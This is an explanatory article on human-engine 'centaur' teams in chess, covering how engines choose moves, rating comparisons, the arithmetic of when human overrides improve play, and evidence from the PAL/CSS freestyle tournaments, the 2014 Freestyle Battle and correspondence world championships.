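# Human overrides and concept transfer in teams of humans and superhuman game engines

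## How to tell whether a human adds anything to an engine

Computer programs now play the board games chess and Go far better than any human. In chess, the change came between 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion Garry Kasparov, and 2005, by which time the matter was settled, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). Go followed about a decade later. People kept using the programs for analysis and training, and in some competitions they have played alongside them.

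An engine is a program that chooses moves in chess or Go. A centaur is a team of one or more humans and one or more engines in which a human makes the final choice of each move. An override is a decision by that human to play something other than the engine's first choice. Researchers study these teams because the games record every decision, and analysts can later score each one with a stronger engine or a longer calculation. Such teams raise the questions of whether a human who can overrule a much stronger engine still improves the result, and whether a human can check or learn reasoning that they could not have produced.

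### How an engine chooses a move

An engine looks ahead by trying each legal move, then each legal reply, then each answer to that reply, building a tree of possible continuations. The tree grows too fast for any computer to follow every branch to the end of the game, so the engine stops somewhere along each branch and estimates how good the position there is. The estimate is traditionally given in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value.

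It then works backwards. Suppose move B allows two replies, which leave the engine at +10 or +20 centipawns, while move A allows one reply that leads to +90 and another that leads to −200. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine, so A is worth −200 and B is worth +10, and the engine plays B. Once it has found the reply worth −200, it can skip every other reply to A, because A is already worse than B. This shortcut is called alpha-beta search, and Stockfish, the leading chess engine, uses it.

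Human experts used to write the rules that produced the estimate at the end of each branch. In 2020 Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network for the job, a mathematical function with many internal numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Against its predecessor, the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero.

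Leela is an open-source chess engine based on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network has learned to estimate who is winning and to weight each legal move, before any calculation, by how promising it looks. The search spends most of its effort on moves with high weights and those that have turned out well so far. Engines of this kind examine far fewer positions than Stockfish but choose them more carefully.

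Both kinds can make mistakes, because the search stops before the end of the game and the estimate can be inaccurate. The human partner sees a recommended move, a number and a line of expected play, but no reasons for any of them.

### What a rating predicts

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and its purpose is to predict results. Counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, the expected score of player A against player B is

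E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. On the December 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE, Magnus Carlsen stood first at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The formula gives Carlsen 1 / (1 + 10^(−12/400)), or 0.517: just under 52 points from 100 games against either of them. A lead of 200 points is worth 0.76 and a lead of 400 points 0.91. After each game a player's rating rises or falls according to how far the result departed from the expectation.

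An expected score doesn't show how many games are won, drawn or lost. A score of 56 points from 100 games could come from 56 wins and 44 losses, or from 12 wins and 88 draws. Results among strong engines are closer to the second pattern. In a table from the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the engine Obsidian 16 drew 46,224 of its 68,778 games.

The best chess engines are rated far above Carlsen, the best human player. In May 2026, the volunteer testers of Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL, 2026) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games, 988 points above Carlsen's 2804. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen would get one draw in about 150 games. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), from a Swedish testing association, ranked Leela first at 3610. Against an engine with that rating, Carlsen would score about one point in 100 games.

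Neither subtraction is sound. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would change no prediction, and the list's overall level is arbitrary. Regular games between two groups of players would put their ratings on a common scale, but engines and leading humans hardly ever meet in serious play. For the same reason, the chess server Lichess tells its users that ratings can be compared only within one pool of players. Even the same engine can have different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess from altered starting positions.

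Adding a constant to one scale would not fix this, because the gap between the scales changes with playing strength. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the engine developer Larry Kaufman observed that two engine lists roughly agree near 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points at the level of strong amateurs. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Laskos tested formulas for converting engine ratings into human ones but had too little data for reliable fits.

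Handicaps measure the gap more directly. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play the human champion evenly with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. This estimate was not a match result, and version 11 is now eight major versions old. The newest release gains up to 44 rating points on the one before it. The exact size of the gap is unknown, but nobody disputes that it is very large.

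### Augmentation and synergy

"The human and the engine did well together" can mean two different things. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, set them out as formulas, building on an earlier meta-analysis of human-AI experiments. Let P be performance on some fixed measure, H the human, A the engine and H+A the team. Then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max(P(H), P(A))

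Augmentation is the team's advantage over the human alone, and synergy is its advantage over whichever member does better alone. Suppose a grandmaster scores 2 per cent against a fixed field of strong engines, Stockfish scores 60 per cent against the same field, and the two together score 55 per cent. Augmentation is then +53 percentage points and synergy is −5. The grandmaster has never scored so well and may well credit the partnership, even though the engine would have done better alone.

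Today the engine is nearly always the stronger member of the team, so the test for synergy is whether the team plays better than the same engine would by following its own first choices, on the same computer and with the same time. A team can win a tournament without meeting this standard, for instance because it had faster hardware or its opponents used weaker programs.

The comparison also needs many games. On one of the rating lists that Banks reports, Leela's rating had a margin of error of 21 points either way after 463 games, and Stockfish 18's was still 9 points after 5,897. A team 10 points stronger than its engine would score 51.4 per cent against it. A few dozen games are too few to distinguish that from an even match, and few human players will ever play thousands. Scoring individual moves is often more practical, provided the judge is clearly stronger than the engine being tested.

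Few researchers have made this comparison. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of related publications on chess and strategic reasoning from 2023 to 2026, and found that only seven evaluated synergy between humans and AI, none of them on language models. The count excludes work from before 2023, including studies of the early centaur tournaments, and no second coder independently coded the whole set. The synergy category also did not separate gains over the human alone from gains over the better member of the team, so fewer than seven groups may have tested for gains over the better member.

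### When an override pays

Synergy, if there is any at the level of moves, has to come from overrides. A centaur that always accepts the first choice plays exactly as the engine does. Let p be the chance that the human's move is better than the engine's, given that the human has decided to override, and let q be the chance that it is worse. (In the remaining cases the two moves are equally good and nothing changes.) Let G be the average gain from a right override and L the average loss from a wrong one. The expected change is pG − qL, so an override pays only if

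pG > qL

If ties are rare enough to ignore, q is 1 − p and the condition becomes p > L / (G + L). If a wrong override loses as much as a right one gains, the human has to be right more than half the time. If it loses four times as much, the human has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

This rule depends on how often the human is right when overriding the engine, not on the human's general skill, and that frequency depends heavily on how often the engine errs. Suppose an engine errs on 5 of 1,000 moves, and a human catches 90 per cent of the errors, always replaces them with a better move, and wrongly overrides only 5 per cent of the good moves. Few people could judge a far stronger player this well. Yet the human would make, on average, 4.5 right overrides and 49.75 wrong ones, so only about one override in twelve would be right. The team does better than the engine alone only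 if the average right override gains more than eleven times what the average wrong one loses.

The following figures show that the same person would have been a valuable partner for a weaker engine. Their detection and false-alarm rates are the same in every row.

| Engine errors per 1,000 moves | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share right | G must exceed L by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
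| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 49.75 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 49.95 | 2% | 56 |

Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is far better than humans at a given kind of decision, human intervention has ever fewer chances to improve the choice but just as many to spoil it, so it can become an "asymmetric error channel". They reason from the structure of the situation and do not measure the effect. They also limit the claim to the decision itself, which here is the choice of a single move. A human may still add something by choosing and configuring the engines, deciding what to analyse for longer, or handling exceptional cases. They expect the boundary between useful and harmful participation to move as engines improve, and they read the history of centaur chess as an example of this shift.

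Despite this arithmetic, the human could still improve on the engine for two reasons. The first is that gains and losses need not be equal. Many chess positions offer several moves of nearly the same value, so a false alarm may lose almost nothing, while a real engine error may turn a win into a draw. A factor of eleven is therefore demanding but not absurd. But a false alarm can also lose the game, and a human who is much weaker than the engine may not be able to tell a harmless false alarm from a losing one.

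The other solution is to override selectively. The figure of 5 errors in 1,000 is an average over all positions, and an engine's errors may cluster. Suppose that the engine errs one time in five in some recognisable type of position. If the same human overrode it only in those positions, 18 overrides per 100 positions would be right and 4 would be wrong, so 82 per cent of the overrides would be correct. This works only if such types exist, a human can recognise them during a game, and they come up often enough to matter.

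### Deciding together and learning beforehand

All of this assumes that human and engine combine at the moment of decision. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish this from diachronic coupling, in which the engine first changes what the human knows and the human later decides without it. Their main example is an experiment in which four grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero.

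Overrides pose no risk here because there is no engine move to overrule. The standard of success also changes. A researcher can measure augmentation by subtracting the players' test scores before the lessons from their scores afterward. Synergy has no clear meaning for this outcome, because the researcher is measuring how much a human has learned, and the engine has no score on that scale. A grandmaster who improves after studying with an engine may still be hundreds of rating points weaker than the engine.

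## The freestyle chess tournaments of 1998 to 2008

Competition between human-engine teams began in 1998 in León, Spain, with a format that Garry Kasparov called Advanced Chess. Each player could consult a computer at the board during the game, but nobody else could help them. Kasparov, then world champion, drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. León hosted further events of this kind for leading players until 2002.

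Freestyle chess let entrants use any number of computers and any human help. The PAL Group, a company in Abu Dhabi, sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. It organised them with the German magazine *Computerschach und Spiele*, so they are usually called the PAL/CSS tournaments. Entrants played from home on ChessBase's server, Playchess.

In the first event, players without a chess title had to play a qualifier, which drew 48 entrants from 20 countries. The best eleven joined titled players and leading computer teams in the main tournament, from which eight entrants advanced to knock-out matches for a first prize of $10,000, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Most later events had an open preliminary tournament, usually of eight rounds, followed by a final in which the best eight or ten entrants all played each other.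 The prize fund was typically $16,000, half of it for the winner. The second event drew 146 entrants, the sixth 112 and the eighth more than 90.

Games were fast by the standards of serious chess. Each side usually had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. The second event allowed only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds, and the seventh allowed 90 minutes plus 30 seconds. With three or four games a day, a centaur could spend eight hours analysing almost without a break.

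### ZackS and the better process

The first event produced the best-known result in freestyle chess. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who entered as ZackS, beat a team led by the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in the final. Their US ratings, 1685 for Cramton and about 1400 for Stephen, were typical of ordinary club players. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) noted that some of their opponents were 1,000 points stronger. Four days earlier, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that a grandmaster using a computer was the strongest chess player in the world.

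In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) described using three ordinary PCs and relying mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each difficult move, they usually picked three or fewer candidates, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each of them explored different lines, and when one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They had prepared their openings thoroughly, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess.

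Their one win in the final relied heavily on preparation. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games and found a strong new idea for move 16 in a correspondence game. By the time it appeared on the board, ZackS had more time on the clock than at the start, because each move added seconds. At move 23 nearly all their engines rated a quiet pawn move highest. The two amateurs overrode them with a queen move, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. They won, but Stephen thought that Dobrov's position might already have been lost five moves earlier, so the result doesn't show that the override helped.

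In his 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded from the tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He credited ZackS with skill in "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

The final by itself is weak evidence for this, since ZackS won one game and drew three. Their earlier results are better evidence. They won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main tournament with 6.5 out of 8, both times a full point ahead of the field. In the main tournament, Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, scored 3.5 points running on 16 processors without human help. A second Hydra with 32 processors and a human partner scored 4, although its owners had installed it only two days earlier and had not fully tested it.

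ZackS remained a good team but did not dominate. They reached the final of the fifth event and finished seventh of ten, then came 54th in the preliminary of the sixth. After six events, their freestyle rating ranked them 33rd among players with at least 15 games. Kasparov also does not specify what "process" means in his comparison. It could mean the two friends' opening preparation, the way they divided up their analysis, or their long experience with engines, which is a kind of expertise that chess ratings do not measure.

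### Did a centaur always win?

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), a paper on simulated human-engine teams, states that a centaur team consistently took first place in the PAL/CSS events. Reports from the time mostly support this, though one case is doubtful. From the seventh event onward, however, the organisers banned automatic engine play, largely because of crashes and lost connections, and required participants to enter every move by hand. The last two winners therefore counted as centaurs under the rules, even if they followed their engines throughout. The first six events are more informative because entrants could leave the engine to play alone.

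| Event | Leader of the preliminary | Winner of the event | Best finish by an engine alone in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2005) | ZackS, centaur | ZackS, centaur | None in the last four |
| 2 (spring 2006) | Vvarkey, engine alone | Zor_champ, unclear | Third, or first if Zor_champ counts |
| 3 (summer 2006) | Rajlich and Intagrand, level on points | Rajlich, centaur | None qualified |
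| 4 (autumn 2006) | Nebula, engine alone | Xakru, centaur | Shared third |
| 5 (spring 2007) | 17 entrants level on points | Flying Saucers, centaur | None, after both qualifiers changed to centaur play |
| 6 (summer 2007) | Mission Control, engine alone | Rajlich, centaur | Sixth |

It is unclear whether Zor_champ, the winner of the second tournament, played as a centaur. Zor_champ was the playing name of the PAL Group's owner, who had Hydra at his disposal. Before the final, ChessBase counted four pure engines among the eight finalists, which is only possible if Zor_champ was one of them. Nickel's report on the final, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006), called Zor_champ a team running Hydra. A month later, ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006) stated that Zor_champ had played as a centaur, but said only that "we must assume" he used several engines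 critically. In the autumn, Nickel's *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* still had only rumours about how Zor_champ used the machine. Centaurs therefore won at least five of the six events in which engines could play alone.

Arno Nickel, who wrote most of these reports, was a correspondence chess grandmaster, a participant and the sponsor's representative. He called the dominance of centaurs "a very good message for Freestyle", but his tables show that engines playing alone also did well. Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, reported that only 24 of the 146 entrants in the second event let an engine play every game, but that one of them won the preliminary with 7.5 points out of 8, using the engine Rybka on a single ordinary processor. At least two more reached the final. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that about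 half the entrants in the sixth event ran engines automatically, and that these entrants took half the places in the final.

Engines on their own thus led three of the six preliminaries but won at most one final. One likely reason is that finalists knew whom they would face and had time to prepare. An engine with a fixed store of opening moves is predictable, and a human opponent could search that store for a line that got the engine into trouble. After engines did well in the second event, the organisers also lengthened the games so that the human partners could contribute more. None of the three stand-alone engines in the tie-breaks for the next final qualified.

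The margins were often small. In the fourth final, the engine Nebula lost its last game and finished one point behind the winning team, Xakru. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, pointed out that a win in that game would have put Nebula level on points with Xakru. Between 60 and 75 per cent of games in the third to sixth finals ended in draws, so a single win could decide the prizes.

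*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) gives the results of the sixth final, which allow a rough comparison between centaurs and engines playing alone. Four finalists had qualified as engines alone and apparently continued that way. Against the five teams that played as centaurs throughout, they won one game, drew 12 and lost 7, a score of 35 per cent. By the Elo formula, this is a centaur advantage of just over 100 points. With only 20 games, the true figure could be far smaller or larger, and the teams differed in hardware and preparation as well as in human involvement. The result still suggests that the centaurs' success in this final was not limited to one lucky first place.

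### What the human partners did

Much of the human contribution was in choosing the opening. At the start of the sixth final, for example, Nick Carlin's team, Flyingfatman, met Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors. The team steered the game into a sharp, heavily analysed variation and then played a fairly new move that took the engine out of its stored openings. Mission Control kept playing quickly, although the position needed long thought. Three moves later the team began an attack that depended on giving up a rook for a knight at move 30. The engine's search found the sacrifice before the team could play it, and the engine resigned after its 26th move.

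Mission Control's searches reached about 21 plies on average, a ply being one move by one side. When the attack began, the consequences of the sacrifice still lay beyond this limit, called the search horizon, so the engine's evaluation did not account for them. Carlin's team also had a limited engine but looked further by using interactive analysis, in which a person plays out a promising line on the analysis board and starts a new search from the final position. The engine then spends its full depth on that line instead of dividing its effort among all the continuations. This is probably what Kasparov meant by coaching a computer, and it requires judging which lines are worth the time.

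Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician with an international rating of 2163, won the fifth event alone, using two copies of the engine Rybka. One ran on a fast four-core computer and searched as deeply as possible for the single best move. The other ran on a slower machine and listed the best two, three or four moves with their values. The values showed Nielsen whether one move was far ahead, leaving little to decide, or several were close and which alternatives to check. In *Freestyle Chess* (Nickel, 2007), Nielsen explained that a centaur has to learn which types of position an engine misjudges and which lines it neglects, and correct for both. Selective overriding of this kind makes sense in theory when an engine's errors cluster.

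Other teams compared the output of several engines. Xakru, the Czech pair who won the fourth event, ran Rybka, Shredder and Loop on up to four computers and kept in touch over the internet from cities 250 kilometres apart. One of them, Roman Chytilek, described his role as "consistent (but responsible) opposition to engines" and said he tried to make positions confusing. When the engines recommended different moves, the players had to choose by analysing each line further or deciding which engine was more reliable in that type of position.

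Human involvement also caused problems. The team Equidistance, with four people and six computers, kept running short of time. Campolungo, a Dutch correspondence player, made two unintended moves in the third final through mouse slips, the first of which turned an equal position into a lost one. In the fourth preliminary, Nickel watched Zor_champ reach an endgame that he could win by giving up a pawn. The onlookers' engines didn't find the breakthrough, and Nickel used the position to argue for combining a strong player with an engine. But Zor_champ, who was rumoured to be such a combination, shuffled pieces for more than ten moves before finding the breakthrough.

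### Regan's comparison of the moves

The many thousands of moves played in the tournaments provide more data than the handful of results that determine the placings. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies the quality of chess play, scored those moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). His data cover 4,374 performances, each containing at least 100 moves by one player or engine in one event or part of a match. Of these, 850 come from the PAL/CSS tournaments. The rest include the León events, correspondence championships and competitions among engines.

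Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse the positions to a fixed depth of 19 plies, and recorded three measures. Move-matching is the percentage of moves that match Stockfish's first choice. Average error is the average value lost per move relative to that first choice, according to Stockfish's evaluation. Scaled error adjusts average error for players' tendency to lose more value per move once one side is ahead. Both error measures exclude positions in which one side leads by more than three pawns.

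Regan's main comparison was between the 850 freestyle performances and 849 performances by engines from the same years. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have filled about half of any list of the best performances. Freestyle performances made up 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 in move-matching, but slightly less than half of the lists for both error measures.

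These findings are compatible because a team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still have a higher average error. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 60 of 100 moves and loses an average of 0.05 pawns on the other 40. Its average error over all 100 moves is 0.020 pawns. An engine that matches on only 55 moves but loses an average of 0.04 pawns on the other 45 has an average error of 0.018 pawns. In move-matching, a harmless alternative and a losing blunder count the same, while a few blunders can dominate the average error. Average error is the more relevant measure of whether human participation improved the play.

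The engines' advantage on error came mainly from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against one another. Those engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, much more than freestyle players had in most events. The extra time may explain part of their accuracy, and a comparison with equal time could have favoured the freestyle teams. When Regan added engine results from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event, freestyle play kept its lead in move-matching and came close to its proportional share on the error measures.

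The choice of judging engine could also affect the outcome. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, but many freestyle teams had relied on older versions of Rybka. Two versions of one program are likely to share preferences and blind spots, so Rybka 3 could have scored those teams' moves too favorably and missed mistakes that both versions would make. Stockfish 4 reduced this problem because only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed during the tournaments. Stockfish 4 was also a recent and strong engine. It rarely searched for more than 20 seconds a move, much less time than the players had used, but Regan argues that even short searches can measure the overall quality of a large set of games.

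Even with a good judge, the 85 places in the top 100 do not establish that humans improved the moves. A team that consults several engines will often settle on the move most of them choose, and another strong engine is likely to choose it too. The freestyle sample also covers all of the PAL/CSS tournaments, including the many entrants who left an engine to play alone. Regan compared freestyle tournaments with engine tournaments, so the figures cannot separate the centaurs from these unaided engines, and they do not measure synergy.

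### Did chess skill matter?

ZackS's victory suggested that a player's ordinary chess strength mattered little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared conventional, centaur and engine-only tournaments. They found that the abilities that made people succeed with engines were unrelated, or even negatively related, to those that win ordinary chess games. They argue that engines replace the calculation and judgement that used to separate strong players from weak ones, and that people now differ in how well they work with the engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein go further and argue that the human's chess skill does not matter at all, and that the gains come from other skills, such as configuring the machine.

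Several results fit this account. About 30 titled players entered the second event, and only two seemed at first to have reached the final. Anson Williams's team won the seventh event, although none of its members, including Williams, had a chess rating. Williams played 51 games in four major freestyle tournaments, winning 23 and losing one, according to The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess*. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who played in the second event, told onlookers that a human brain was better than Rybka "on 6/7 days of the week". By the earlier arithmetic, such players overrode the engine too often. The ChessBase report that recorded Nakamura's remark described how they forced through their own moves and noticed too late that the tactics had gone wrong.

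Other results suggest that chess skill mattered. Three of the last four teams remaining in the first event had grandmasters. Vasik Rajlich, who won the third and sixth events, was an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, and played with another, Iweta Rajlich. The grandmaster Michal Krasenkow also belonged to the team that won the third event and came second in the one before. *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) gives "brilliant positional ideas produced by the human players" as the deciding factor. But Vasik Rajlich had also written the team's engine, Rybka, so the team had exceptional knowledge of both the engine and chess.

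The entry rules may also have made chess strength look less useful than it was. In 2005 titled players could go straight into the main tournament, but amateurs had to qualify, so the amateurs in the main event had already shown that they could use engines well. Some of the grandmasters may have had little practice with them. Later events waived the entry fee for titled players, which again made it easy for strong players to try the format unprepared. Chess knowledge could therefore have helped among players with equal engine experience, even if rating had a weak or negative relation to success among all entrants.

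### Hardware, extra engines and self-selection

The centaurs' results could have come from better equipment rather than from human decisions, and hardware clearly mattered to some extent. Nielsen reached the fourth final with an ordinary two-core computer, then borrowed a much faster one from Rajlich and doubted he could have finished second without it. ChessBase warned in its guide for participants that a strong player with a weak computer and little engine experience had no chance of a top place, while a weak player with a very powerful machine and well-prepared openings could win a prize with some luck.

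The evidence suggests that a team needed enough hardware to compete but gained less and less from having more, so processing power does not explain who won. Mission Control had more processors than any known rival in the sixth event and finished sixth in the final. Nickel borrowed an eight-core workstation for the fifth final, drew all nine games and concluded that preparation and chess knowledge mattered more than hardware. Doubling an engine's speed adds only a little to its search depth, and a good decision about which moves to analyse can be worth more than a faster machine.

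Using several engines may also explain the teams' advantage, since one engine may catch an error that another misses. If this were the main reason, a simple program that picked the most popular move could have replaced the human. Nielsen's win with copies of a single engine is evidence against this explanation. In the same final, the team Etaoin Shrdlu used about five different engines and shared third place, 1.5 points behind. Nielsen believed that someone who knew one engine's weaknesses well would gain little from a second or third opinion. One tournament isn't enough to show that he was right, and Xakru had won the previous event with three engines. No PAL/CSS entrant is known to have tried a majority vote without human judgement, so the value of extra engines was largely untested in these tournaments.

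Self-selection is harder to rule out. Entrants decided whether to intervene, and many changed their minds during an event. In the second tournament, 25 switched between centaur and engine-only play, some to escape the stress and others because their engine was doing badly. Both engine-only qualifiers for the fifth final changed to centaur play because they expected specially prepared opponents. In the fourth final, the Finnish player Icy45 switched from centaur to engine-only play after scoring 2 points from 6 games. Carlin let an engine play the first six rounds of the sixth preliminary and took over for the rest. When people choose their method according to how well they are doing, the difference between the two groups' scores reflects those choices as well as the effect of human intervention.

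A fair test of human intervention would have given two entrants the same computer, engine and prepared openings and let only one of them intervene. The closest case in the PAL/CSS events is the entry of Dennis Breder, a German International Master who played as Klosterfrau in the sixth final. Breder had time to play only two of the nine games as a centaur and left the other seven to the engine. The engine alone scored 4.5 points out of 7, including a win on time in a drawish position. Breder drew both of his centaur games, against the eventual champion and the 32-processor Mission Control. Klosterfrau finished half a point behind the winner, level with two full-time centaur teams.

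## Correspondence chess and later team events

Centaurs won most of the PAL/CSS tournaments, but engines improved quickly after the series ended in 2008. In 2014, centaurs played against engines working alone in another large freestyle tournament. Correspondence chess ought to suit human partners even better, because players have days for each move and can check every idea before they overrule the engine.

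### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The Freestyle Battle ran on the InfinityChess server from February to April 2014. Thirty invited players from freestyle, correspondence and computer chess each played all the others once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. Intagrand won with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point ahead of Maximus (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) describes Intagrand as a team of four that included Anson Williams, the winner of the seventh PAL/CSS event. Maximus was Alvin Alcala, a Filipino engineer who competed alone.

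In the interim report *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counted 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 rounds of the event. The centaurs won 24, the engines won 13 and 59 were drawn, which made the score 53.5 to 42.5. People often cite this as a centaur victory by 53 wins to 42, but those numbers are rounded points.

A tally of wins means little without the number of games. If 53 wins and 42 losses were the whole record, the centaurs would have scored 56 per cent, but with 500 draws added they would have scored only 51 per cent. Centaurs also made up about 83 per cent of the field, so they would have collected most of the tournament's wins even if they had played no better than the engines. Nickel avoided this problem by counting only games between the two groups.

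The centaurs scored just under 56 per cent in those games, equivalent to an advantage of about 40 rating points. Chance could shift a score from 96 games by about six percentage points either way, so the true advantage could have been anything from nothing to just over 80 points. The centaurs also had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. Weighting the two colours equally reduces their overall score to about 54 per cent. Since 20 of their 24 wins came with White, Nickel concluded that they gained mainly by exploiting the opening, and that they had almost no superiority when the opening gave them no advantage.

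Differences in hardware also complicate the comparison. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on much more powerful computers than most of the field used. In 30 games against centaurs, Cryptic won four, lost four and drew 22. The centaurs' whole lead came from the other 66 games, in which they scored 58 per cent. Some of their opponents in those games were engines replacing centaur players who had other obligations that day.

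Human partners also lost points through carelessness. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists five games in which a blunder clearly changed the result. Three were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves, one of which allowed checkmate in a game that should have been a draw. An engine bug decided the fourth game, and in the fifth a player lost an endgame that was a draw according to the endgame database.

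One missed win shows how much a human can help an engine and how easily the human can fail to do so. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, traded into an equal endgame because his engines found nothing better. A queen check would have won, but it required a rook sacrifice that paid off about ten moves later. In later tests on an ordinary four-core computer, the engine Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to choose the check, while Stockfish took three. When the tester entered the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. This guidance saved time, but only someone who already suspected that the check was worth examining could have given it, and Stockfish needed only three minutes without it.

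### How correspondence games end

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship in correspondence chess on its own server. Players may use engines, databases of past games and endgame databases, but they choose each move themselves, so every entrant is a centaur. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* gives the usual time limit as 50 days for ten moves, with 45 days of leave a year. A final normally has 17 players and 136 games, and takes two years or more.

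Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in 1968 with 14 points from 16 games, three more than anyone else and a score that is now out of reach. The figures below for the 26th to 28th finals come from Nickel (2015), in *Correspondence Chess*, who compiled them while a few games were still in progress. Those for the next four finals come from the American correspondence league CCLA. The last two rows come from the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for two successive years (Tani, 2025; Tani, 2026), written by the ICCF official in charge of title tournaments.

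| World championship final | Finished games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th (began 2010) | 135 | 110 | 81.5% |
| 27th (began 2011) | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th (began 2013) | 121 | 109 | 90.1% |
| 29th (began 2015) | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
| 34th (began December 2024) | about 57 of 105 | all | 100% |

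The recent finals were less competitive than the table suggests. In the 32nd, one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without him, the final had 116 draws and four decisive games, a draw rate of 97 per cent, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so Bock may have given up the tournament rather than been outplayed.

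Jon Edwards of the United States won that final on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. He acknowledges that one win came from a clerical error. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, concluded that technical issues had decided the title more than skill.

All ten decisive games in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion. His other six games were draws, as were all 120 games between the other players. Ten players shared the title. Withdrawals had affected earlier results too. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, on a tournament that began in 2009, records three of the last-placed player's losses as defaults.

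Draw rates are also very high outside the finals. By November 2025, about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments were drawn, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025).

### Why draws reveal so little

A mistake affects the score only if it turns a draw into a loss or a win into a draw. When nearly every game is a draw, a human partner can improve or worsen many moves without changing any results.

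Suppose an engine playing alone makes a losing mistake in one game in 100, and a human partner would prevent half of these mistakes. Against the engine alone, the team would win 1 per cent of its games, lose 0.5 per cent and draw the rest, for an overall score of 50.25 per cent. It would need about 2,400 games before its lead was twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Stephen Ham, the top-rated American in ICCF play in 2021, had played 240 ICCF games by then. Detecting a partner who instead added a losing mistake in one game in 200 would take even more games.

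All 120 games that did not involve Dronov were drawn, so the true rate of decisive games between such players is probably below 2.5 per cent. Overrides that lose games must therefore be rare, either because the players seldom override their engines or because they have weeks to check before they do. Freestyle players had only 90 minutes, so they were much more exposed to their own errors.

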